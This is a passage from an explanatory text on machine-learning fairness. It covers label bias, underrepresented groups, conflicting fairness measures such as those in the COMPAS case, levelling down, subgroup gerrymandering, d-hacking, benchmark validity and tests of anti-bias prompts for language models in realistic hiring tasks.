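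A better label is not always available. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) notes that in many fields the true outcome is unknown or very hard to obtain, and that the labels developers use instead may contain unjustified preferences. For example, an employer may know which applicants its managers hired but not how the rejected ones would have performed. Even a count of chronic conditions leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

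In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues measured the damage from bad labels by adding them deliberately. For eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but left the test data alone. They then compared true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies.

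| Share of positive labels changed | Gap between men and women, income data | Gap between men and women, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The harm depended partly on proxies. In two datasets where the other features revealed little about race, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers changed every positive label. Without good proxies, a model cannot easily apply the lower labels to one group alone. In one of these datasets, the gap also stayed small partly because the model became worse at identifying positive cases in the advantaged group. In the income data, deleting the features most closely related to gender weakened the effect. Removing proxies can therefore limit the harm from bad labels without correcting them.

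### When the data contains less about one group

Speech recognition systems can fail people without relying on any misleading cue. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research in which systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers. It attributes the difference mainly to training data dominated by Standard American English. A system trained on few examples of a pronunciation may not have learned to recognise it.

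Ordinary training makes this worse because it minimises the average loss. If $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples come from group $g$, and $\hat{R}_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in that group, the training loss is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(f)$$

When a model is trained to minimise its average loss, each group's influence on training is proportional to its share of the examples. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this to the automated scoring of students' answers, where high-scoring students who were still learning English supplied less than 1% of the responses. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and a change to the model would lower that group's average loss by 10 units but raise everyone else's by 0.2. The overall loss would rise by about 0.1, so training would favour the model without the change.

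Reweighting can give a small group more influence but cannot add information about it. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so an average based on 100 people is ten times as uncertain as one based on 10,000 equally varied people. Counting each of the 100 people a hundred times would not reduce that uncertainty.

How much a group's share of the training data matters depends on whether a model can apply what it learns from other groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* with a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They retrained its last layer on equally sized datasets with different mixes of digits. Changing the proportions of red and green digits made almost no difference to accuracy on either colour. But when they reduced the share of digits below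 five, or of those above five, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply. Both groups had the same proportion of odd and even digits, so group membership was not a shortcut to the answer, and accuracy dropped because the network had fewer examples of those digits to learn from.

Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation, among examples with the same label. Their measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that an example from each group falls in any given region. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, and a developer trains two final layers on different mixes of the groups. The researchers prove that, for any group $a$,

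$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \leq 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are the two models' overall accuracies, and the subscript marks accuracy in group $a$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The experiments on medical images fit this explanation. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set contained none of them. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not they were included in the retraining. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues warn that these results apply only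 to the groups they defined. A model that is insensitive to the balance between white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of one particular ethnic group.

Ceccon and colleagues argue that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation. When they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap in true positive rates widened significantly in only two of eight cases. It rose from 0.08 to 0.21 for gender in the income data and from 0.01 to 0.06 for gender in the chest X-rays. Removing 80% of the women from the income data left the gap at 0.09. For marital status in the same data, removing the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.29. Most of these tests used simple models on tables of data, where a rule learned from one group may work well enough for another, so they are weak evidence about speech or images.

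*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, published in 2025, found a similar pattern. It tested models that outline the prostate on scans from 32 matched pairs of Black and White patients. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant only when the training set contained no Black patients, but 32 pairs are too few to rule out smaller differences.

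Adding data does not reliably solve the problem either. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) used intensive-care records and added training data from patients with different types of admission. For Asian patients, accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations tested, by up to 4.2 percentage points. Changes in their share of the training data did not reliably predict changes in accuracy.

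Gulamali and colleagues got better results on chest X-rays by estimating which patients' images were harder to learn from and using those estimates to decide whose data to collect. They scored how well a model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, with 0.5 again being no better than guessing. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For pneumothorax, air around the lung, it rose from 0.68 to 0.70 for Black patients and stayed at 0.73 for White patients. A larger model did not benefit consistently. Its pneumothorax score for Black patients was 0.74 with or without the targeted data, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for White patients.

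A dataset can also include many people from a group but record their information poorly. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of whom were Black. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, and White participants who reported one had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Among Black participants, a reported family history made no measurable difference. Black participants were also more likely to say that they did not know their family history and less likely to report a positive one, although their cancer rate was higher. Many cases among their relatives were probably missing from the data.

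A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so having no recorded history counts as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. Zink and colleagues found that such a model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When they added race and let the weight on family history differ by race, the predictions matched the actual rates better in both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Part of this increase came from the new model accounting for the higher cancer rate among Black participants. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely improved, from 0.608 to 0.611.

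Removing race from this model to make it fairer would reduce the number of Black patients marked for screening. But the researchers warn that using race can also do harm, for example when the label is biased. In the health-cost case, a model given patients' race could have learned that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, and might have given them even lower scores.

### When the outcome is more common in one group

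Different measures of fairness can conflict even when labels are good and data is plentiful. This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both were right and that the two findings are connected.

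Four quantities describe how such a tool performs in a group. The base rate, $p$, is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffend whom it labels low-risk. Chouldechova's identity connects them:

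$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of $N$ people, $Np$ reoffend, and the tool correctly labels $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong high-risk labels. The false positive rate is the number of wrong high-risk labels divided by $N(1-p)$, the number of people who do not reoffend.

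Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 240 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 100 | 60 |
| PPV | 400 of 500, or 80% | 240 of 300, or 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 60 of 700, or about 8.6% |

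A person in the first group who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as such a person in the second group. This can happen even when the data are labelled correctly and the model uses no spurious cue. The developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure.

| What the developer makes equal | False positive rates | False negative rates | PPV |
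|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | 20% and 8.6% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 8.6% and 8.6% | 66% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Both error rates | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 63% |

Removing cues cannot resolve the conflict, because the identity contains no term for the features a model uses. Changing the features may change the PPV and the error rates, but the new values must satisfy the same equation. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or if the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

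In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, then by the identity the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate.

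Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot also give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average among those who do not.

### Accurate predictions or equal outcomes

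Mathematics alone cannot determine which measure to give up. One view is that a model need only predict a valid label accurately to be fair. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS fits this view, as does a long tradition in educational testing that treats a calibrated test as free from predictive bias. Its supporters can argue that two defendants with the same chance of reoffending should get the same score. To equalise false positive rates, a court might have to apply different cut-offs to different groups, or miss many more people in one group who will reoffend. On this view, differences in error rates that come only from base rates reflect society, and changing the scores would hide them without addressing their causes.

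Many things could still count as bias under this view. The health-cost algorithm fails because its label was not valid for choosing the sickest patients. The cancer model without race fails because the same score meant a higher risk for Black participants. But calibration alone is a weak test. A tool that scored everyone at their group's base rate would be calibrated, but it would not distinguish between individuals within a group. Anyone who holds this view therefore also has to ask whether the model predicts as accurately for each group as the available data allows.

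The opposing view is that unequal errors or outcomes are themselves the wrong. A person who will not reoffend did not choose the group's base rate, but it affects the chance of a false label. Chouldechova shows how this turns into unequal punishment. If a high-risk label means three years in prison and a low-risk label means one, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend differ by

$$(3 - 1) \times (0.200 - 0.086) \approx 0.23 \text{ years}$$

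or nearly three months in the example above.

People who hold this view disagree about what should be equal. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss the rule that a lender should approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. They object that the rule ignores how discrimination by employers can make it harder for disabled people to repay a loan. Equal selection rates would take no account of past repayment, but they note that equal rates make little sense for arrests for violent crime, which men commit more often. Someone concerned with outcomes may also look beyond a single model, for instance at applicants whom many employers reject because they all use the same model.

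Comparing selection rates can also miss bias against a group with greater needs. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically put forward. By that measure, the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black patients, but it passed over some who were sicker than White patients it selected.

| Situation | If accurate prediction of a valid label is enough | If unequal errors or outcomes are the wrong |
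|---|---|---|
| A model predicts cost when the purpose is to find need | Biased, because the label is not valid | Biased, because sicker patients in one group miss out |
| Poor data leads to more errors for one group | Biased if scores mean different things, or if better data or modelling could reduce the errors | Biased, even if nobody can yet reduce the errors |
| PPV is equal but false positive rates differ because of base rates | Not biased | Biased |
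| Error rates are equal but PPV differs because of base rates | Biased, because the same label means different risks | Not biased by error rates, but possibly by selection rates |

Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and argues that a tool's effect depends on how people use it. In court, a high-risk label can lead to a longer sentence, so a false positive harms the defendant. In a care programme, the same kind of label brings extra help, so a false negative harms the patient more than a false positive does.

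Both sides need to know whether the label is valid. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the crime in police records depends partly on how closely the police watch different groups, so the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% may partly reflect policing. Better records could bring the base rates closer together and reduce the conflict between the two measures of fairness. If a real difference remained, someone would still have to decide which measure mattered more.

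## Fairness scores that improve without a fairer model

A developer can calculate a fairness measure correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The fix may have guaranteed a better score in advance, or the score may have improved because the model now works less well for everyone. An average can also hide how badly the model treats the people it treats worst, and a developer who tries enough models will find one that looks fair by luck.

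### Testing a fix with its own definition

Suppose a lender wants to approve the same share of men and women. It ranks the applicants within each group by a model's score and approves the top 30% of each. In other words, for each group $g$ it picks a cut-off $t_g$ such that

$$P(S > t_g \mid G = g) = 0.3$$

where $S$ is the score and $G$ the applicant's group. The gap in approval rates is now 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, however good or bad the scores are.

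Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, and that the scores predict repayment well for men but no better than chance for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

A reliable man has a 90% chance of approval, compared with 30% for a reliable woman. The gap in overall approval rates is zero despite this difference, and it would still be zero if the lender replaced the model with a lottery. Measuring the gender component of neutral words after hard debiasing is circular in the same way, because hard debiasing sets that component to zero.

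Testing on the training data can also guarantee a good score, because a network that has memorised those examples shows no gap in error rates on them. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe this problem in research on image models in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, citing *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), which examined a range of published methods for equalising error rates. None of the methods determined those rates using held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training. The methods reduced inequality, but probably because the models had become worse overall.

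### Levelling down

Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 90% of patients in one group and 80% in another, and a fix makes it right for 78% in both. The fix closes the gap, but with 1,000 patients in each group, wrong diagnoses rise from 100 to 220 in the first group and from 200 to 220 in the second, the group the fix was meant to help.

| Model | First group | Second group | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
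|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 80% |
| After the fix | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 78% |
| An alternative | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 84% |

A developer who judges these models by the gap alone will choose the second, although the third is better for both groups. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why ordinary methods tend to do this. A rule that requires equal selection rates doesn't specify the rate, so a model can satisfy it by selecting everyone or nobody. Developers usually pick the most accurate model whose rates are close enough to equal. Equalizing the rates loses the least accuracy when it changes the decisions the model is least confident about, because those are often wrong anyway.

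Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 people in one group and 10 of 100 in another. Within each group, the first decision the developer changes lowers accuracy by one unit, the second by two, and so on. Raising the second group to 30 takes 20 changes and lowers accuracy by 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units. Selecting 20 people from each group takes ten changes per group and lowers accuracy by only 55 + 55 = 110 units. The most accurate way to equalize the selection rates therefore takes ten selections away from the first group. If places are unlimited, that loss doesn't help the second group, which could have gained its ten extra selections without it.

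To show that this happens with standard tools, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census records. They allowed more complex models than the example does, so that the models could treat men and women differently. Under each of three definitions of fairness, the toolkit raised the relevant rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. An example from IBM's toolkit had the same result.

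At least one group gained in those examples, but the results for image models were worse. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group, as in the diagnostic example. Both sets of results come from published methods and toolkits, so they are weak evidence about how often deployed systems are levelled down. Researchers often publish only the gap, so readers can't tell which groups gained and which lost.

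Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. On the census records, they raised women's selection rate to match men's without changing the rate for men. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as the usual method did, without reducing the selection rate or the accuracy for men. These results come from the training data, so they show that such models exist, but not how well the models would work for new people.

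Some philosophers think equality can justify making some people worse off. Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, so they think a world in which everyone is equally badly off is better in at least one respect than an unequal one. Others value equality for its effects. American colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so equal funding means less for some men's teams. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, to support same-sex couples who wanted to marry. Similarly, a developer could make a model worse for the best-served group to stop a company from deploying it until it works acceptably for everyone.

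These arguments are strongest when resources are scarce or the loss is temporary. If an employer has ten vacancies, hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another. But missing a cancer in one patient does not help a doctor find it in another. Removing a benefit can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in machine learning, where developers seldom name any further goal it would serve.

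### Equal by each attribute, unequal in combination

In the earlier example of 400 applicants, acceptance rates were equal across attribute A but not across attribute B, so a developer who checked both would have found the problem. Now suppose the model accepts only applicants for whom A and B are equal.

| | B = 1 | B = 0 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 100 of 100 accepted | 0 of 100 accepted | 50% |
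| A = 0 | 0 of 100 accepted | 100 of 100 accepted | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | |

The rates are now equal by A and by B, but the groups defined by both A and B have rates of either 100% or 0%. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. They named the problem after gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

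Checking every pair of attributes may not be enough either. Suppose there are three yes-or-no attributes, all eight combinations are equally common, and the model accepts people who have an even number of the attributes. The model then accepts 50% of every group defined by one or two attributes, but it accepts everyone in four of the eight combinations and no one in the other four.

The best-known real case is less extreme. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classified people as male or female from photographs. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The gaps between men and women overall, and between lighter- and darker-skinned people overall, were smaller. These 2018 figures are no guide to current products.

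Kearns and colleagues score the unfairness towards a group $g$ as

$$\gamma(g) = P(g) \times \big|\,P(\text{accept} \mid g) - P(\text{accept})\,\big|$$

which is the group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the table, each combined group scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and each group defined by a single attribute scores zero. The score gives little weight to small groups because their rates are hard to estimate. A group that makes up 1% of the population scores only 0.005 even if its acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so a low score is compatible with severe treatment of a small minority.

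The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations, or 59,048 groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified. Demanding equality for every conceivable set of people would also make no sense, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a set with a 100% error rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule about protected attributes can define.

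They prove that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants, and someone guesses that it accepts everyone in $g$ and rejects everyone else. If $\alpha$ is the group's share of applicants and $p_g$ its acceptance rate, the guess is right with probability

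$$\alpha p_g + \left[(1-\alpha) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha p_g\right)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\left(p_g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term counts members whom the model accepts, and the bracket counts non-members whom it rejects. If the model favours the group, the guess beats chance by exactly twice the group's unfairness score, and if the model disfavours the group, the opposite guess beats chance by that amount. Searching for a mistreated group is therefore the same as searching for a good predictor.

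Learning theorists already knew that the search for mistreated groups can be very hard. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can complete it on every dataset in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even for groups as simple as "women with a disability who belong to a religious minority", when there are many attributes to combine. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often find good predictors in practice, so they can often find mistreated groups too. A search that finds nothing may still have missed a group.

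Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether the problem arises without anyone intending it. On four datasets, they trained simple models to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then searched for combined groups with unequal rates. This training usually helped combined groups somewhat, but on three of the datasets the models still treated those groups much less equally than models trained to protect them directly. The exception was a set of law students' records, where equalising rates for single attributes was almost enough to equalise them for combined groups too.

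Protecting combined groups directly made the model moderately less accurate. In data on American communities, where the task was to predict high rates of violent crime, the worst group's unfairness score fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this means the difference in false positive rates fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The researchers measured these results on the training data, so the improvement might be smaller for new cases.

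### Picking the luckiest model

Fairness scores come from samples, so they vary by chance. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, all of which would accept 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run. The developer tests each model on a separate random sample of 200 men and 200 women. The true gap is always 10 points, but the measured gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

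or 4.7 points. Any one model has only about a 4% chance of showing a gap smaller than two points in either direction. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, and with 100 models it is about 98%. If the developer deploys the model with the smallest measured gap, its average gap among new applicants will still be 10 points.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) demonstrated this in *D-Hacking* with real mortgage records from Boston. They trained four common kinds of model, using Fairlearn to reduce the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, and repeated this with ten random training-test splits. The last column of the table comes from the split in which logistic regression, the least fair model on average, had its smallest gap.

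| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

A developer who saw only the last column would choose logistic regression as the fairest model, although its average gap was about twice that of any other model. On a set of German credit records, logistic regression again had the largest average gap of the four models, at 9.2 points, but its gap fell to 0.8 points in one division of the data.

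The name "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) comes from p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until a result looks statistically significant. A developer can d-hack by accident, for example by trying several random seeds (the numbers that set a model's starting point) and keeping the best result. Developers can also pick the cut-off or stopping point that gives the best score. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse late in training, so two developers who stopped the same training run at different times could report very different scores.

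Trying many models can be legitimate. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to do so in housing, employment and credit. A prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, and some have less unequal effects than others. One objection is that the search might never end, because the next model could always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) responds with statistical tools for establishing when a company has searched enough.

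A search can find a real improvement, but the score used to choose the model will usually exaggerate it. The developer needs to measure the chosen model again on data that played no part in choosing it. If the developer then uses the new result to choose a different model, that data no longer provides an independent test. *D-Hacking* also recommends that developers announce their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose multiverse analysis, which evaluates many combinations of reasonable design decisions so that readers can see how much the score depends on them.

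### Picking the most flattering measure

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose which fairness measures to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes developers who calculate many measures and publish only the favourable ones. Since common measures can conflict when base rates differ between groups, a model that fails one may well pass another. The published numbers can all be true, but readers don't learn that the model failed other measures.

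Jourdan and colleagues found that whether a fix appeared to help could depend on the fairness measure. Removing names and gendered words from the biographies narrowed the true positive rate gap between male and female surgeons, but widened the gap in predictive parity, which compares how often the model is right when it predicts "surgeon".

The measures gave conflicting results because the retrained models predicted "surgeon" for more women. Suppose there are 100 female surgeons, and a model labels 60 women as surgeons, 50 of them correctly. It identifies 50% of the female surgeons, and 83% of those labels are correct. If it labels 90 women as surgeons, 65 of them correctly, it identifies 65% of the female surgeons, but only 72% of the labels are correct. A developer could truthfully report that the model had become better or worse for women, depending on the measure used.

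Small samples make the choice of measure even easier to abuse. Jourdan and colleagues trained 200 models on samples of different sizes. A sample of 10,000 biographies contains only 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set, so a single biography changes their recognition rate by almost seven percentage points. Most of the small samples showed a gap in favour of male surgeons, but some showed the opposite. Jourdan and colleagues recommend using several measures and training enough models to see how much each measure varies, but say that someone who knows the field still has to decide which measures are relevant.

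### Benchmarks that disagree

A method's reputation depends on the datasets that researchers use to test it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* looked for reasons why the best method on Waterbirds did so badly on NICO++. It proposes three tests for a benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse for some groups than for others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
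- Benchmarks that are difficult for similar reasons should rank methods similarly.

The third test needs a measure of how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. The paper trains one model in the ordinary way and another that gives small groups more weight, then compares how well they predict the labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

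If $K$ is large, discouraging the model from using the spurious cue helps a lot. If $K$ is near zero or negative, the worst group is probably hard for some other reason.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | DFR | 87.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss | 37.8% |

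A different method performs best on each of these four benchmarks. In the earlier published results that first revealed the disagreement, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, but in the paper's own runs it was LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples. The ranking can therefore change even on the same benchmark. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI, whose creators never meant it to measure reliance on spurious cues, passed the first two but failed the third.

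LaBonte and colleagues found a reason why the same fix can raise worst-group accuracy on one benchmark and lower it on another. They discarded training images until both labels were equally common. In Waterbirds, this meant discarding about 70% of the landbirds, including most of the rare landbirds over water, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, blond hair is the less common label, so the fix kept all the blond men and made them a larger share of the data, and worst-group accuracy rose.

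*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* recommends that developers calculate $K$ for their own data, which requires group labels, and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Choosing this way gave the best worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets, though often by a small margin. One of the eight was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, on which image models do worse for non-Western regions. Its $K$ was low, and the chosen method raised worst-group accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. The paper questions whether methods designed for spurious correlations are useful for reducing that disparity.

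## Fixes that pass the test and fail in use

A fairness score measures how fair a model is with the inputs, instructions and people in one test. An employer who deploys a language model adds details such as the company, the job and a limit on interviews, and a hospital uses an image model with its own patients and scanners. Researchers have tested whether fixes still work under such changes in hiring and medical imaging.

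### Anti-bias prompts in a realistic hiring task

Earlier studies found that telling a language model not to discriminate almost eliminated race and gender gaps in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer might write.

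Karvonen and Marks used paired résumés, a method economists developed to measure discrimination by human employers. Researchers copy a résumé and change only the name and pronouns, so that the copies appear to come from Black and White men and women. Any systematic difference in interview rates must then come from the names and pronouns. Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stern warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal treatment.

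The realistic prompts named an employer and included the description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows how many percentage points more often three commercial models chose Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, with written reasoning | Meta's details and top-10% rule, with written reasoning |
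|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 1.1 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | – | – | 2.4 | 7.8 |

The researchers switched to the older Claude model for the last two columns because the newer one rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule. Gemini's results could easily mislead a developer. With Meta's details and written reasoning, the gap almost disappeared, but a few sentences about selectivity brought it back.

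Four models with downloadable weights followed the same pattern. Mistral Small 24B (January 2025) had the largest average gap, which rose from 1.9 percentage points with the simple prompt to 11.6 with Meta's details. Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin. When few people get interviews, a large relative difference can look small in percentage points. Under one instruction with the top-10% rule, GPT-4o chose Black candidates at twice the rate of White ones (12.6% versus 6.3%), a difference of about six points.

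Stricter selection can widen the gap between two groups' interview rates even when the model's underlying bias stays the same. Suppose a model scores applicants on a bell curve, adds a bonus of a quarter of a standard deviation for one group, and interviews everyone above a cut-off. If 95% of the other group get interviews, about 97% of the favoured group do. Raising the cut-off until only 40% of the other group get interviews lowers the favoured group's rate to about 50%, so the gap grows from two percentage points to ten.

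This explains only part of the increase in Mistral's gap. Its overall interview rate fell from 87% to 40%, and on the same assumptions, a fixed bonus would have widened the gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5. The rest of the increase suggests that the added text made the model respond more strongly to race.

### A bias in the unexpected direction

Whenever realistic details produced a substantial gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. This happened with text from Meta, General Motors and Palantir. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it. Even with the stern warning, which explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 10.8 points more often.

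Because much of the concern about hiring tools is that they will disadvantage Black people and women, a developer might test only for that. With Meta's details and the legal reminder, Mistral selected 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of White candidates for interviews. A test that checks only whether Black candidates do worse would pass this model. A developer who assumed the bias was against Black candidates might even add an instruction that widened the gap. The test has to check for differences in both directions, because a White man who loses an interview over his name has also suffered discrimination.

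The direction of the bias can also change from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024). Claude 3 Haiku (2024) favoured women by 5.8 points.

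Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the older bias and later made more balanced corrections. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained. GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) showed no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named a real employer and job but contained no culture text or top-10% rule, so the result does not show that the model would pass the harder test.

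### Clues in the résumé and silence in the reasoning

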